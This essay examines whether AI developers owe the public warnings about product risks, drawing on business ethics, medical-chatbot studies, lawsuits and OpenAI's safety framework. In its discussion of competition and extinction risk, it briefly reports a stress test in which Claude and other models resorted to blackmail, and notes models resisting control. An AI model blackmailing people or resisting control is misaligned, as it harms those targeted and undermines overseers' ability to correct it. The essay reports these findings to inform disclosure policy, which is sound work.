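# Whether large AI companies have a duty to disclose the risks of their products, and how their ethics teams are organised

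## What does it mean for an AI company to disclose a risk?

Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic train the AI models behind chatbots, search summaries and image generators. Their staff test a model before release and watch how people use it afterwards, so they tend to learn of its faults before anyone else does. Disclosure means making information about such a risk available to someone outside the company. A warning is narrower: it is a disclosure addressed to the people at risk, so that they can protect themselves. A company can disclose a good deal without warning anybody. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Risks Count?*

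### Silence, half-truths and lies

A company may have a moral duty to disclose a risk, a legal duty, or both, and it often has only one. For example, some AI tools help people write posts and interpret other people's, and a bias in the model can skew the opinions that readers see. In the EU this bias, "while problematic, is still legal", according to *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026). A developer who finds such a bias may have no legal reason to disclose it, even if users think they had a right to know.

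A duty not to deceive differs from a duty to volunteer information. Carson (2001), in *Deception and Withholding Information in Sales*, argues that sellers have separate duties to warn customers of hazards, to refrain from lying and deception, to answer questions fully and honestly, and not to steer people towards purchases likely to harm them. A seller who stays silent about a hazard breaks the duty to warn but may not have deceived anyone. Holley (1998), in *Information Disclosure in Sales*, defends a broader duty to volunteer whatever information a buyer would need to judge reasonably whether to buy, which covers poor quality as well as danger.

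American securities law similarly distinguishes half-truths from silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors argued that a company had broken a rule against securities fraud by leaving out information that a separate rule required. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, SCOTUSblog reports, because the fraud rule covers lies and half-truths but not pure silence. JD Supra quotes the Court's example of a child who eats a whole cake, which is a pure omission if the child says nothing about it and a half-truth if the child admits only to having had dessert.

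AI companies can easily tell half-truths about their products, because a model can do well on one test and badly on another. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to three language models that are now old. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The team then asked 1,298 people in the UK to work through the scenarios, some with one of the models and some with whatever they would normally use at home. Those with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than those without. If a developer ran this experiment on its own product and published only the 94.9% figure, the figure would be true but would mislead readers about how well the product helps a sick person. Allmendinger and colleagues point to a version of this problem in company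 filings, where describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened can mislead investors.

### Who needs to know what

The right content for a disclosure depends on who receives it. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice shows how far the needs diverge.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health feature, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 variants. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. Asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. It made no such error in 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis.

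A user with worsening asthma needs to be told to go to the emergency department even if the chatbot suggests waiting. The user might also want to know that mentioning a relative's reassurance can change the chatbot's answer. In borderline cases, such remarks raised the share of altered recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. A general disclaimer includes neither warning. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that a man sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking care before a pulmonary embolism, and that OpenAI's position was that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals.

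Carson says a tobacco seller need not warn customers about smoking, because almost everyone understands the risk. But someone selling a car with anti-lock brakes should caution the buyer, because pumping them in an emergency, as drivers did with older brakes, can lengthen the stopping distance. The risk that chatbots make mistakes is probably closer to the tobacco case by now. The asthma problem is closer to the brakes case, because a careful user who first tried the chatbot on a stroke would have been reassured.

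**Third parties** are people affected by a product they neither bought nor used, such as a patient whose doctor consults a chatbot. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use language models. The patient never sees the notices on the doctor's screen, and has to know that the doctor used the tool before they can ask sensible questions. The doctor needs to know what kind of error to look for. When Wu and colleagues tested AI systems on real requests from doctors for specialist advice, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, meaning that the system left out something the patient needed. Advising doctors to check for what is missing is therefore more useful than advising them to check for mistakes.

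A regulator can order changes, so it needs details that would be useless to a patient: the test cases, the exact prompts, the scoring rules, the complaints received, and whether a later version fixed the fault. It needs all of these to check the company's claims independently.

An **investor** wants to know whether the fault will cost the company money. It might, for instance through a lawsuit. In October 2026, *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reported that a family was suing OpenAI over the death of a user with epilepsy. US securities rules use a standard of financial materiality, under which a company must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. The rival standard, impact materiality, also covers risks to other people that may never cost the company money. Allmendinger and colleagues give two examples from November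 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings covered the general type of risk behind the chatbot's message, but they did not cover the type behind the Turkish outlets' losses, either before or after the event.

The **wider public**, by contrast, has to decide whether companies should sell such tools and on what terms. To do that, it needs error rates and something to compare them with. Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. A company that published only its error rate could deter people from using a tool that is better than no advice.

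### Kinds of risk

A **known defect** is a failure that the company has evidence of and can describe. It can be hard to decide when the evidence amounts to knowledge, as with the ChatGPT Health result. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) replied to that result within weeks in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, which has since been revised. They ran the original cases through six general-purpose models, but not ChatGPT Health itself. With the original exam-style prompt, which forced a choice between four letters, the models underrated the emergencies in 17% of responses. When the models answered in free text, the rate rose to 50%, but all of those responses advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the scale counted as too slow. In a separate experiment on a similar asthma case, one model never picked the emergency letter in 25 tries,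 but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely.

So a developer could honestly leave out the 52% headline figure. It would have a harder time defending a decision not to mention asthma, because all eight of the replication's errors under the original prompt were on a single asthma case.

In **foreseeable misuse**, the product works as designed but someone uses it to do harm, as when fraudsters run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The targets most need a warning, but they may not be customers of the company that made the deepfake tool. A warning that is too detailed can also teach people how to misuse the product.

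Some harms are spread across society. No single reader can show how a slight bias in the information supply harmed them, or avoid the harm by being careful, so a warning label does little. If disclosure helps, it does so by giving regulators, researchers and voters information they can act on together. Allmendinger and colleagues add that such harms rarely give any individual a claim against the company, which removes one of the usual pressures to disclose.

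**Speculative future risks** are harms that have not happened yet. For example, a developer might suspect that its next model, or the one after, could help someone build a biological weapon. The evidence consists of laboratory tests and forecasts, and the developer has to decide how much of it justifies a warning. Waiting for proof makes the warning too late to be useful, but an early warning may be wrong, and a dire forecast can also promote the product by making it sound capable.

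Misinformation, meaning false or misleading information whatever the intent, can fall into more than one of these groups. A chatbot that invents a fact for one user has a defect. A propagandist who uses it to generate a thousand fake news articles is misusing a working product, and a slow loss of trust in all news is a harm to society. A company can disclose that its chatbot invents facts without mentioning the risks of propaganda or lost trust in news.

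### Warning about a product, reporting a person

The phrase "duty to warn" is also used in a different debate, about whether an AI company should report a dangerous user to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia over disturbing conversations. Staff discussed telling the authorities, but the company decided the case did not meet its threshold for doing so. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and then died by suicide. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) compares the company's position with that of a psychotherapist. In the Tarasoff case, California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. By Lior's count, 29 US states now impose a duty to warn or protect, and another 17 permit therapists to disclose a threat.

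Unlike a product warning, which informs many people about a product and exposes nobody's private life, a report to the police discloses information about one person, drawn from that person's conversations, and relies on a prediction of what the person will do. Lior notes that even trained therapists predict violence poorly, that chatbot users often name no victim, and that false alarms would be common among so many users. A broad duty to report might even tempt companies to stop monitoring so that they could claim ignorance, though Lior expects courts to reject deliberate blindness as a defence.

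One lawsuit can involve both duties. A father suing Google over the suicide of his son, who used Gemini, claims that the company failed to warn about the product. This claim concerns what Google should have told every user. The complaint also states that Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks and that nobody restricted it, which bears on what the company should have done about him in particular.

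Companies set their own thresholds for calling the police. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published after the shooting, OpenAI committed to notifying law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". When a government requests user data, OpenAI releases it only in response to valid legal process or in emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2025). Courts have not yet settled whether the law requires more. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also asked a California court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge families' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to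 dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.

### What someone inside has to find first

British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police about conversations that staff had flagged as dangerous, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. If this is true, staff identified the danger, but their superiors did not pass the information on.

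A company can disclose only the risks that someone inside has looked for, found and been free to report, so disclosure depends partly on its ethics teams. Bean and colleagues found that neither standard medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted how badly real people would do with the models, so a developer that relied on those tests would have had nothing to disclose. Developers often overlook misinformation, malicious use and risks from the way people interact with a model, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025). Users cannot see some patterns of harm that build up over months of conversation, so *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) includes a duty on developers to monitor for them. To outsiders, a company that never looked for risks resembles one that looked and kept quiet. Most of the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge no AI risks, and *Unmitigated?*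 (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot tell whether a company manages its risks well without disclosing them or does not manage them at all.

"Ethics team" serves as a loose name for several kinds of specialist:

- Responsible AI researchers study whether a system treats groups of people unfairly and what it does to those who never chose to use it.
- Red-teamers attack a model on purpose, usually before release, to find out what it can be made to do.
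- Safety researchers test for severe dangers, such as help with weapons, and work on keeping models under human control.
- Trust and safety staff watch the product in use; at OpenAI, automated systems flag conversations and trained reviewers then read them in context.
- Policy and legal staff help decide how much of what the others find goes into regulatory filings and into the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, known risks and safeguards.

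## Why might a developer owe the public a warning?

Once staff have found a risk, the company has to decide whether to tell anyone outside. The moral argument for telling people has five premises:

1. The developer knows of a serious risk, or could learn of it cheaply.
2. The people at risk cannot see it for themselves.
3. If they knew, they could protect themselves or refuse the product.
4. Telling them costs little compared with the harm it could prevent.
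5. Someone who creates a risk and profits from it has a stronger duty to warn than a bystander has.

A developer owes users a warning mainly because they cannot see the risk. Although they chose the product, they cannot agree to a risk they have no way of knowing about. Third parties did not choose the product and have no dealings with the developer, so warning them might be a kindness that the developer is free to withhold, unless creating the risk gives it a duty to them too.

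### What a company owes its users

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* sets out three views of what manufacturers owe, taken from the textbook author Manuel Velasquez. On the **contract view**, a manufacturer must accurately disclose all the risks of its product. On the **due care view**, it must take care to prevent injuries to buyers. On the **social costs view**, it must pay for any injury the product causes, even if it took care and disclosed everything. A company could have all three duties.

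The views require different things of a company whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. On the contract view, the company meets its duty by telling users about the fault, and anyone who then keeps using the chatbot accepts the risk. On the due care view, a warning is only one of several precautions, and the company should also fix the fault if it reasonably can. The social costs view gives the company a financial reason to find and reduce the risk, but does not directly require it to tell anyone.

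Other philosophers argue for a duty to warn on different grounds. Carson thinks sellers must warn customers of hazards because the golden rule requires sellers to treat customers as they would want to be treated. Another approach starts from the observation that markets work well only if buyers understand what they are buying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its central idea as a duty not to exploit market failures, even when the law allows it. On this view, companies should follow the rules that an all-knowing regulator would write if regulation cost nothing. Such a regulator would presumably not let a developer profit from its users' ignorance of a serious fault.

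John Hasnas argues in *The Mirage of Product Safety* that companies have a duty to disclose the risks of their products that are not obvious, but no duty to make the products safe. He thinks safety is subjective, so companies have no objective standard to meet. A review of *The Oxford Handbook of Business Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the argument with cars. Manufacturers could build cars like tanks, which would protect drivers better but would cost far more and be less useful. Calling a car safe means that it is safe enough given its benefits, its cost and the person driving it, and people weigh these differently. Companies should therefore disclose the hidden risks and let people decide for themselves. Hasnas bases this on a general duty of honest dealing, which rules out "deceptively dangerous" products.

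If companies have no duty to make products safe, disclosure is the user's main protection, so it needs to be good. A health chatbot that handles strokes well and asthma attacks badly, as ChatGPT Health did in tests, is a fairly clear example of a deceptively dangerous product. Unlike the due care view, Hasnas's view would allow a developer that had clearly disclosed the asthma problem to keep selling the chatbot without fixing it.

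However, honest dealing does little for third parties, who are not dealing with the company. It also gives a company no obvious reason to look for faults, since a developer that never tested its chatbot on asthma cases, and never implied that it had, has not deceived anybody.

Companies can also reply that everyone already knows chatbots make mistakes. Ausness, a law professor at the University of Kentucky, notes that some legal doctrines protect the makers of products with obvious hazards, and that personal autonomy and consumer choice can sometimes outweigh safety. That seems right for kitchen knives, but knowing that chatbots make mistakes would not have alerted anyone to the asthma problem.

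A developer that says a fault was too well known to need a warning cannot easily also claim that nobody could have foreseen it. A 2025 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog argues that companies have a duty to anticipate and monitor the failures they already know about. Its examples are that chatbots confidently make things up, AI systems struggle when the world differs from their training data, and automation changes how people behave.

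### Candour over a long relationship

Most product warnings come at the point of sale, but people can use the same AI assistant for months while its developer keeps changing it. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that developers of such assistants are fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, exercises judgment on another person's behalf and has to put that person's interests first.

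Lange's argument starts from three features of long-term use: the developer controls things that matter to the user's welfare, the user cannot check what the developer is doing, and the user comes to rely on the assistant. To be a fiduciary, the developer must also have undertaken to act in the user's interest, since employers have control over their employees' welfare without being their fiduciaries. Lange thinks the developer does this by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned and invites people to rely on it. Fiduciary law typically treats such an undertaking as binding even if the terms of service deny it.

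A fiduciary has a duty of candour, which means telling the other person what they need to know to protect themselves, both at the start and whenever something important changes. Lange cites research on Replika, an AI companion app that changed how its companions behaved in an undisclosed update, which no warning at sign-up could have covered. After the update, the share of posts about mental health in its user community rose roughly fivefold.

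Sign-up warnings also work badly for permanent faults such as flattery, because people forget the warnings or assume that their current conversation is an exception. Lange therefore concludes that the assistant itself must be candid during the conversation.

The weakest step is probably the undertaking. A developer could say that a friendly tone is a style of interface, not a promise. That is hard to believe of a companion app built to express affection, though more plausible for a coding tool. Lange sets the threshold low enough that a general-purpose assistant meets it if someone has used it for months, customised it and told it a lot about themselves.

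A fiduciary duty of candour requires more of developers than the contract view does, but it covers fewer people. It may not cover someone who asks a chatbot one question or someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. It does not cover third parties, because a fiduciary owes its duties to the particular people who rely on it.

### People who never used the product

In August 2000 the tyre company Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers, after treads had peeled off and vehicles had rolled over. Regulators eventually linked such incidents to more than 100 deaths. Ford's chief executive called the problem "a Firestone tire issue, not a vehicle issue". In *Radials, Rollovers and Responsibility*, Noggle and Palmer (2005) used the dispute to work out why we usually blame a product's maker more than its seller.

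A product's maker creates its hazards as well as passing them on, which is all a seller does. Philosophers who think in terms of duties hold people responsible only for what they could have avoided, and a seller who did not make the product has no direct control over whether it is defective. Utilitarians want responsibility to fall where it will prevent the most harm at the lowest cost, and the maker can usually find and fix a defect more cheaply than anyone else.

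Both arguments apply whether or not the victim bought anything, so they cover a pedestrian hit by the car as well as its driver. They also cover a patient whose doctor consults a chatbot. There is also an argument from fairness, because the developer profits from a risk that somebody else bears.

The Ford case also bears on which company should give the warning. Ford set an unusually low tyre pressure to make the Explorer more stable, and later had Firestone make the tyres about 10% lighter to improve fuel economy. Noggle and Palmer conclude that Ford's responsibility was similar to Firestone's. A business that builds an app on another company's AI model, and writes the instructions the model follows, is in a similar position to Ford. It should warn people about the faults its own choices add, and the model's developer should warn them about the faults in the model.

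AI developers also keep more control over their products after release than carmakers do. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) argues that companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm, because they keep some control after release and can monitor how people use the chatbot, even though they cannot fully control what it writes. This argument is weaker for models that people download and run themselves.

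Someone with special knowledge of a risk might have a duty to third parties even if they did not create the risk, as with a therapist's duty to warn. Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, writes that under the logic of this duty, someone who has special knowledge of a serious threat and is in a position to address it may have to act. On this reasoning, a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in a rival's model might have to speak up too. Many people would call that admirable but optional, though they are less likely to say so when the flaw is in the developer's own model.

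A bigger difficulty is that third parties often cannot act on a warning, so the developer has to inform a regulator or somebody else who can act for them instead. A patient can at least ask the doctor about the chatbot, but readers cannot opt out of a slight bias in the news. Disclosure can also protect people who never read it. Allmendinger and colleagues note that US mines had fewer injuries once their operators had to report on safety to investors, although the miners themselves presumably did not read the reports.

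### What a warning costs

Even demanding accounts of the duty to inform make some allowance for cost. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Denis Arnold argues that employers must tell workers about hazards, at least when doing so is cheap. Several objections to AI warnings are, in effect, arguments that providing them is not cheap.

False alarms are one drawback of warning the public. Let *p* be the chance that a suspected risk is real, *H* the harm that a warning would prevent if it is, and *L* the loss the warning would cause, including the benefits missed by people it scares off. A warning is worth giving when *p* × *H* is greater than *L*. If the preventable harm is a hundred times the loss, any probability above 1% is enough, so the company does not need to be sure. It can also reduce the loss by wording the warning carefully. "We have seen this in testing and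 do not yet know why" will scare off fewer people than "do not use this product".

A company that suspects a reported risk is a false alarm should try to find out whether it is. The drug company Merck got the painkiller Vioxx approved in 1999. A trial published the next year indicated that Vioxx could lead to up to four times as many heart attacks as a rival drug, naproxen. Merck responded that naproxen protected the heart and Vioxx had no effect on it. If this had been true, a warning about Vioxx would have been a mistake. But Motoarcă (2022) reports in *Patients, Corporate Attorneys, and Moral Obligations* that Merck did nothing to test the idea, mainly because it feared losing profits if it had to put warnings on the label.

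A warning can also help attackers if it contains an information hazard, which is true information that someone could use to cause harm, such as a method for getting past a chatbot's safeguards. Computer security has long had the same problem with software flaws, and the usual answer is to give different people different amounts of detail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, found support for sharing general insights widely while reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Some participants wanted the level of detail to depend on the recipient's security clearance or legal mandate.

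Publishing a general finding while withholding the details works less well if the finding is itself dangerous, for example because attackers would learn from it that something they had thought impossible can be done. Companies can also use security as an excuse for hiding embarrassing results, though this is harder if they give the full details to an outside body.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for silence, because most warnings describe what a product does to people and reveal little about how to build it. For example, a rival learns almost nothing useful from a chatbot's error rate on questions about medicines. If explaining a fault would expose training methods, the developer can describe the fault without explaining its cause.

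It is also unclear whether secrecy has much moral weight against a serious injury. The philosopher Richard De George concludes that moral arguments do not settle the nature or extent of intellectual property rights, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Motoarcă argues for relaxing the duty of confidentiality for lawyers at medical companies in egregious cases of potential harm to third parties.

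*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes letting developers keep their training practices secret, but making those that do so liable for every reported effect of their models unless they can show that the model was not to blame. Developers that registered their practices with a public authority would instead be held to a recognised standard of compliance. Proving that a model did not cause something would often be very hard, so the proposal would push developers strongly towards registering.

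Another worry is that **companies that disclose risks will lose customers to those that don't**. *Unmitigated?* concludes that companies get little credit for disclosing AI risks and may even be criticised for it, because disclosure is not yet normal. Companies can also keep risks hidden for years. Ford and Firestone settled lawsuits under confidentiality agreements, and the US road safety regulator apparently learned of the problem only in 1998, when an insurance company reported the accidents.

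Some customers should leave once they know a product's risks, so lost sales alone are not a reason to withhold a warning. But the warning hurts customers if they leave for a worse product whose maker has disclosed nothing. This is a good reason to make every company disclose. Until that happens, a candid company can publish comparisons with its competitors' products. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Anthropic found that its model Claude resorted to blackmail in an extreme stress test, and said that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies did too.

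Some critics complain instead that **warnings are advertising**. CBS News reports that some people in Silicon Valley accuse Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of exaggerating AI's risks to boost the company's reputation and business. Amodei replied that some of the claims can be verified now and that others depend on the future. Others can try to repeat the blackmail test, for example, but his suggestion that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years can't be checked yet.

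Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei had toned down the jobs warning and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had changed his message in a similar way, as both companies headed for stock market listings. If frightening forecasts were simply good advertising, one would expect more of them before a share sale. The timing suggests that commercial pressure may affect what executives say about risk, though they may also have changed their minds.

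A company's warning can be true or false whatever its motives, so it is more useful to check whether the warning covers what goes wrong, how often, and what people can do about it.

### Companies that would rather not know

If a company has to disclose only the risks it knows about, it can avoid the duty by not finding out about them. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Age of Greed* describes a US bill that would have made it a crime for companies not to warn customers or workers within 15 days of learning of a significant risk of harm or death. The bill would not have required a warning from a company that never learned of the risk.

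*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) compares the two approaches using an economic model. Once a company knows about a risk, consumers are better off if the company has to disclose it. But companies gather more information when they are free to withhold bad news, and this effect can be large enough to make voluntary disclosure better overall.

A duty to publish safety test results can discourage a company from testing. Suppose a test costs $1 million and is equally likely to produce a good result, which would add $4 million to profits when published, or a bad one, which would take $4 million away. If the company can withhold a bad result, the test brings in $2 million on average, or $1 million after paying for it. If the company has to publish either way, the possible gain and loss cancel out, and it would lose $1 million on average by testing.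 It therefore doesn't run the test, and nobody learns about the risk.

More testing is not always good. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) found that voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to gather information, and that mandatory disclosure is the better rule for sellers. But in AI, where developers often overlook whole categories of risk, too little testing seems the more likely problem.

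The standard reply in law and ethics is to apply the duty to what a company knew or should have known. A company that skips a test any reasonable developer would have run is then in the same position as one that ran the test and hid the result. In the example, testing becomes cheaper again if skipping it exposes the company to an expected loss of more than $1 million.

Industry custom is a poor guide to what a reasonable developer would look for, because every company might be neglecting the same test. *Operational Agency* (2026) draws on an old legal example in which tugboat operators had a duty to monitor weather warnings once radios were available, whatever the industry custom. It argues that the availability of safety logs and risk assessments from AI systems likewise creates a duty to act on them.

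Published lists of known failures also make it hard for a developer to claim that it had no reason to check whether its chatbot makes things up. According to the Blog of the APA, the business ethicist Daryl Koehn would blame a company less for outcomes that nobody could have foreseen, but the company would still have to respond quickly once they appeared.

Lange goes further, arguing that a developer wrongs its users if it could detect a growing pattern of harm among them and does not, even if it could not have prevented the harm. Lange accepts the excuse that monitoring is too expensive only if independent reviewers, with access to the developer's data and the right to publish, have checked the claim.

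A developer might instead design a system that cannot detect such patterns and say it did so to protect privacy. Lange accepts this if privacy was the real reason, and wants developers to document their reasons so that others can review them. Documentation is better than nothing, but a company can write down a respectable reason for almost any decision. Lange also admits that a duty to know gives developers more power over users, because developers have to watch users more closely.

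The same problem arises with dangerous users. Lior proposes a narrow duty to warn that applies only when an AI system flags someone's behaviour and humans review it. This would reduce false alarms, but a company could escape the duty by employing fewer reviewers. The duty would therefore need to include a minimum standard of review.

Another solution is to change who pays for harm. Under strict liability, companies pay for any harm their products cause, however careful they were. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, it then makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. Buyers who expect full compensation have no reason to avoid a riskier product, so disclosing a risk no longer reduces sales. The social costs view therefore matters for disclosure after all. But no payment can fully compensate someone for their own death, and a person who cannot prove that a biased chatbot misled them will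 get nothing.

Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggested rewarding openness with safe harbours, which protect companies from some liability when they report risks early. A safe harbour and a "should have known" standard could work together if the protection went only to companies that had looked for risks and reported them promptly.

### Three test cases

Suppose a developer's tests show that its chatbot gets one in twenty questions about drug interactions wrong, and the developer does not disclose this. Users know that chatbots make mistakes, but they don't know this error rate. If they did, they could ask a pharmacist. Publishing the figure would not help attackers and would help rivals very little. Hasnas's view, the contract view and the due care view all favour disclosure. Doctors who use the chatbot need the figure too, because their patients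 are also at risk.

The painkiller Vioxx shows how people can be harmed when a company withholds what it knows about a product's risks. Motoarcă reports that a 1998 internal trial found almost six times as many cardiovascular events among Vioxx patients as among those taking other arthritis drugs or placebos, and that Merck did not publish it. When a later internal analysis found that Vioxx carried twice the heart attack risk of other painkillers, Merck gave regulators only part of the results. About 20 million Americans took the drug before Merck withdrew it in 2004. One study estimated that 27,000 heart attacks and cardiac deaths might have been avoided if patients had taken something else.

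**A weakness that attackers could use.** Suppose red-teamers find a way of wording requests that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon. Publishing the wording would endanger the people the warning is supposed to protect, and ordinary users could do nothing useful with it. The details should go quickly and privately to the people who can use them: the developer's engineers, businesses that run the model, other developers whose models may share the weakness, and government specialists.

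Even if the details stay private, the public has a claim to know that the model had a serious weakness and whether the developer has fixed it. A fix may be difficult because knowledge that helps an attacker can also be valuable to honest users. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, told CBS News that the capabilities that could help someone make a biological weapon are usually the ones that could help make vaccines. The developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the details may need to stay private for much longer.

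**A disputed risk of extinction.** Some philosophers and AI researchers think very powerful AI could destroy humanity, and others think we will avoid this by aligning AI systems with human values. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have challenged the second view, and their critics have defended it. No developer knows which side is right in the way that Merck knew its trial results.

*H* in the formula is the harm that a warning would prevent, so the size of a risk does not by itself settle whether a developer owes the public a warning. Even a tiny chance of extinction is an enormous expected harm, since everyone would die, but a warning that nobody can act on prevents none of it. An individual cannot take precautions against extinction or opt out of it. Governments can act, and voters can put pressure on them, so a useful disclosure would be aimed at collective decisions.

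A developer can warn the public about a risk without settling how likely it is. It can publish its test results, including cases where a model resisted control, along with its researchers' estimates of the risk and how much they disagree. It can also say what evidence would make it stop development. Executives who privately consider the risk serious but tell the public not to worry are being dishonest, even if the risk turns out to be small.

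Developers may also need to disclose risks early. *The Conscience Fallacy* cites an argument by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that testing a model shortly before its public release is inadequate because risk arises earlier, during development and internal use. At that stage the model has no customers, so any duty to disclose has to come from the fact that the developer is creating the risk, rather than from honesty towards buyers or users.

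## What have developers known and said about misinformation?

Developers have talked publicly about misinformation since at least 2019, so we can compare what they said with what researchers later measured. Misinformation covers three risks, which harm different people.

**False answers** can harm users who act on them, and sometimes the people described in them. A warning can prompt users to check an answer before relying on it, but it does little for someone a chatbot has wrongly described as a criminal.

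**Disinformation**, or deliberate misinformation, harms readers who may never have used the model that generated it. A warning that some social media accounts are fake does not help these readers identify which ones. A platform that knows which accounts are fake can remove them, so platforms need this information most.

**Persuasion** can do harm even if every word is true. It can also do good, since chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories. The worry is that whoever controls a popular chatbot could secretly use it to push a cause. That would harm the people it misled and, if it swayed an election, everyone else who has to live with the result. Users who knew which cause the chatbot was being used to promote could at least be more suspicious of its arguments.

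### The early warnings

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in fairly fluent English. It released only a small version because, it said, people could use the full one to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam. It also warned the public, including people who would never use the model, that they would need to become more sceptical of text they found online.

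Some researchers accused OpenAI of hype when it warned that GPT-2 could be misused and delayed releasing the full model. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019, by which time two recent graduates had already built and published their own copy. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although readers in a Cornell University survey had rated the full model's writing nearly 7 out of 10 for credibility. The warning looks correct but early, because OpenAI was shutting down influence operations that used its models by 2024. Few people lost anything by waiting nine months for the full model.

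In its system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, OpenAI reported that the model scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor on an internal test of avoiding made-up facts. But the company warned that such errors could become more dangerous as models improved, because users who found a model reliable on familiar subjects would trust it on unfamiliar ones. Its red-teamers thought GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. OpenAI added that a flood of false information could make people doubt information in general.

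So OpenAI can't claim to have been surprised by later problems with false answers or propaganda. It is less clear that the company warned its users, because the system card was a 60-page technical document that few of the people asking ChatGPT for facts are likely to have read.

### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It covered four kinds of dangerous ability: hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, acting autonomously, and persuasion. OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical on each, and committed to deploying only those that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. In principle, a model that still scored high or critical for persuasion could have been blocked from release.

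"Medium" meant roughly as persuasive as typical human writing, and "critical" meant able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI rated GPT-4o, released in 2024, as borderline medium. In its tests, the model's articles were no more persuasive overall than those by professional writers, but they were more persuasive in three cases out of twelve.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not include it among the three areas it tracks, or among the "research categories" that OpenAI studies because they might become severe later. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would handle persuasion in other ways, including its published rules for how models should behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

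OpenAI gave two reasons for removing persuasion from its framework, both quoted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. It said that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, such as standards for labelling where content came from. It also said that persuasion does not meet the framework's threshold for severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Mowshowitz replied that the need for a wider response "does not get OpenAI off the hook". Fortune (2025) reported that other critics also singled out the removal.

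OpenAI's second reason is partly fair. A gradual shift in public opinion is quite different from a biological attack, and a framework that tries to cover every risk may handle them all poorly. But the change also removed a disclosure. OpenAI replaced the persuasion score with limits on what customers and models may do, and these don't show the public how persuasive a new model is. The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, reported results for biology, hacking and AI self-improvement, but no persuasion score.

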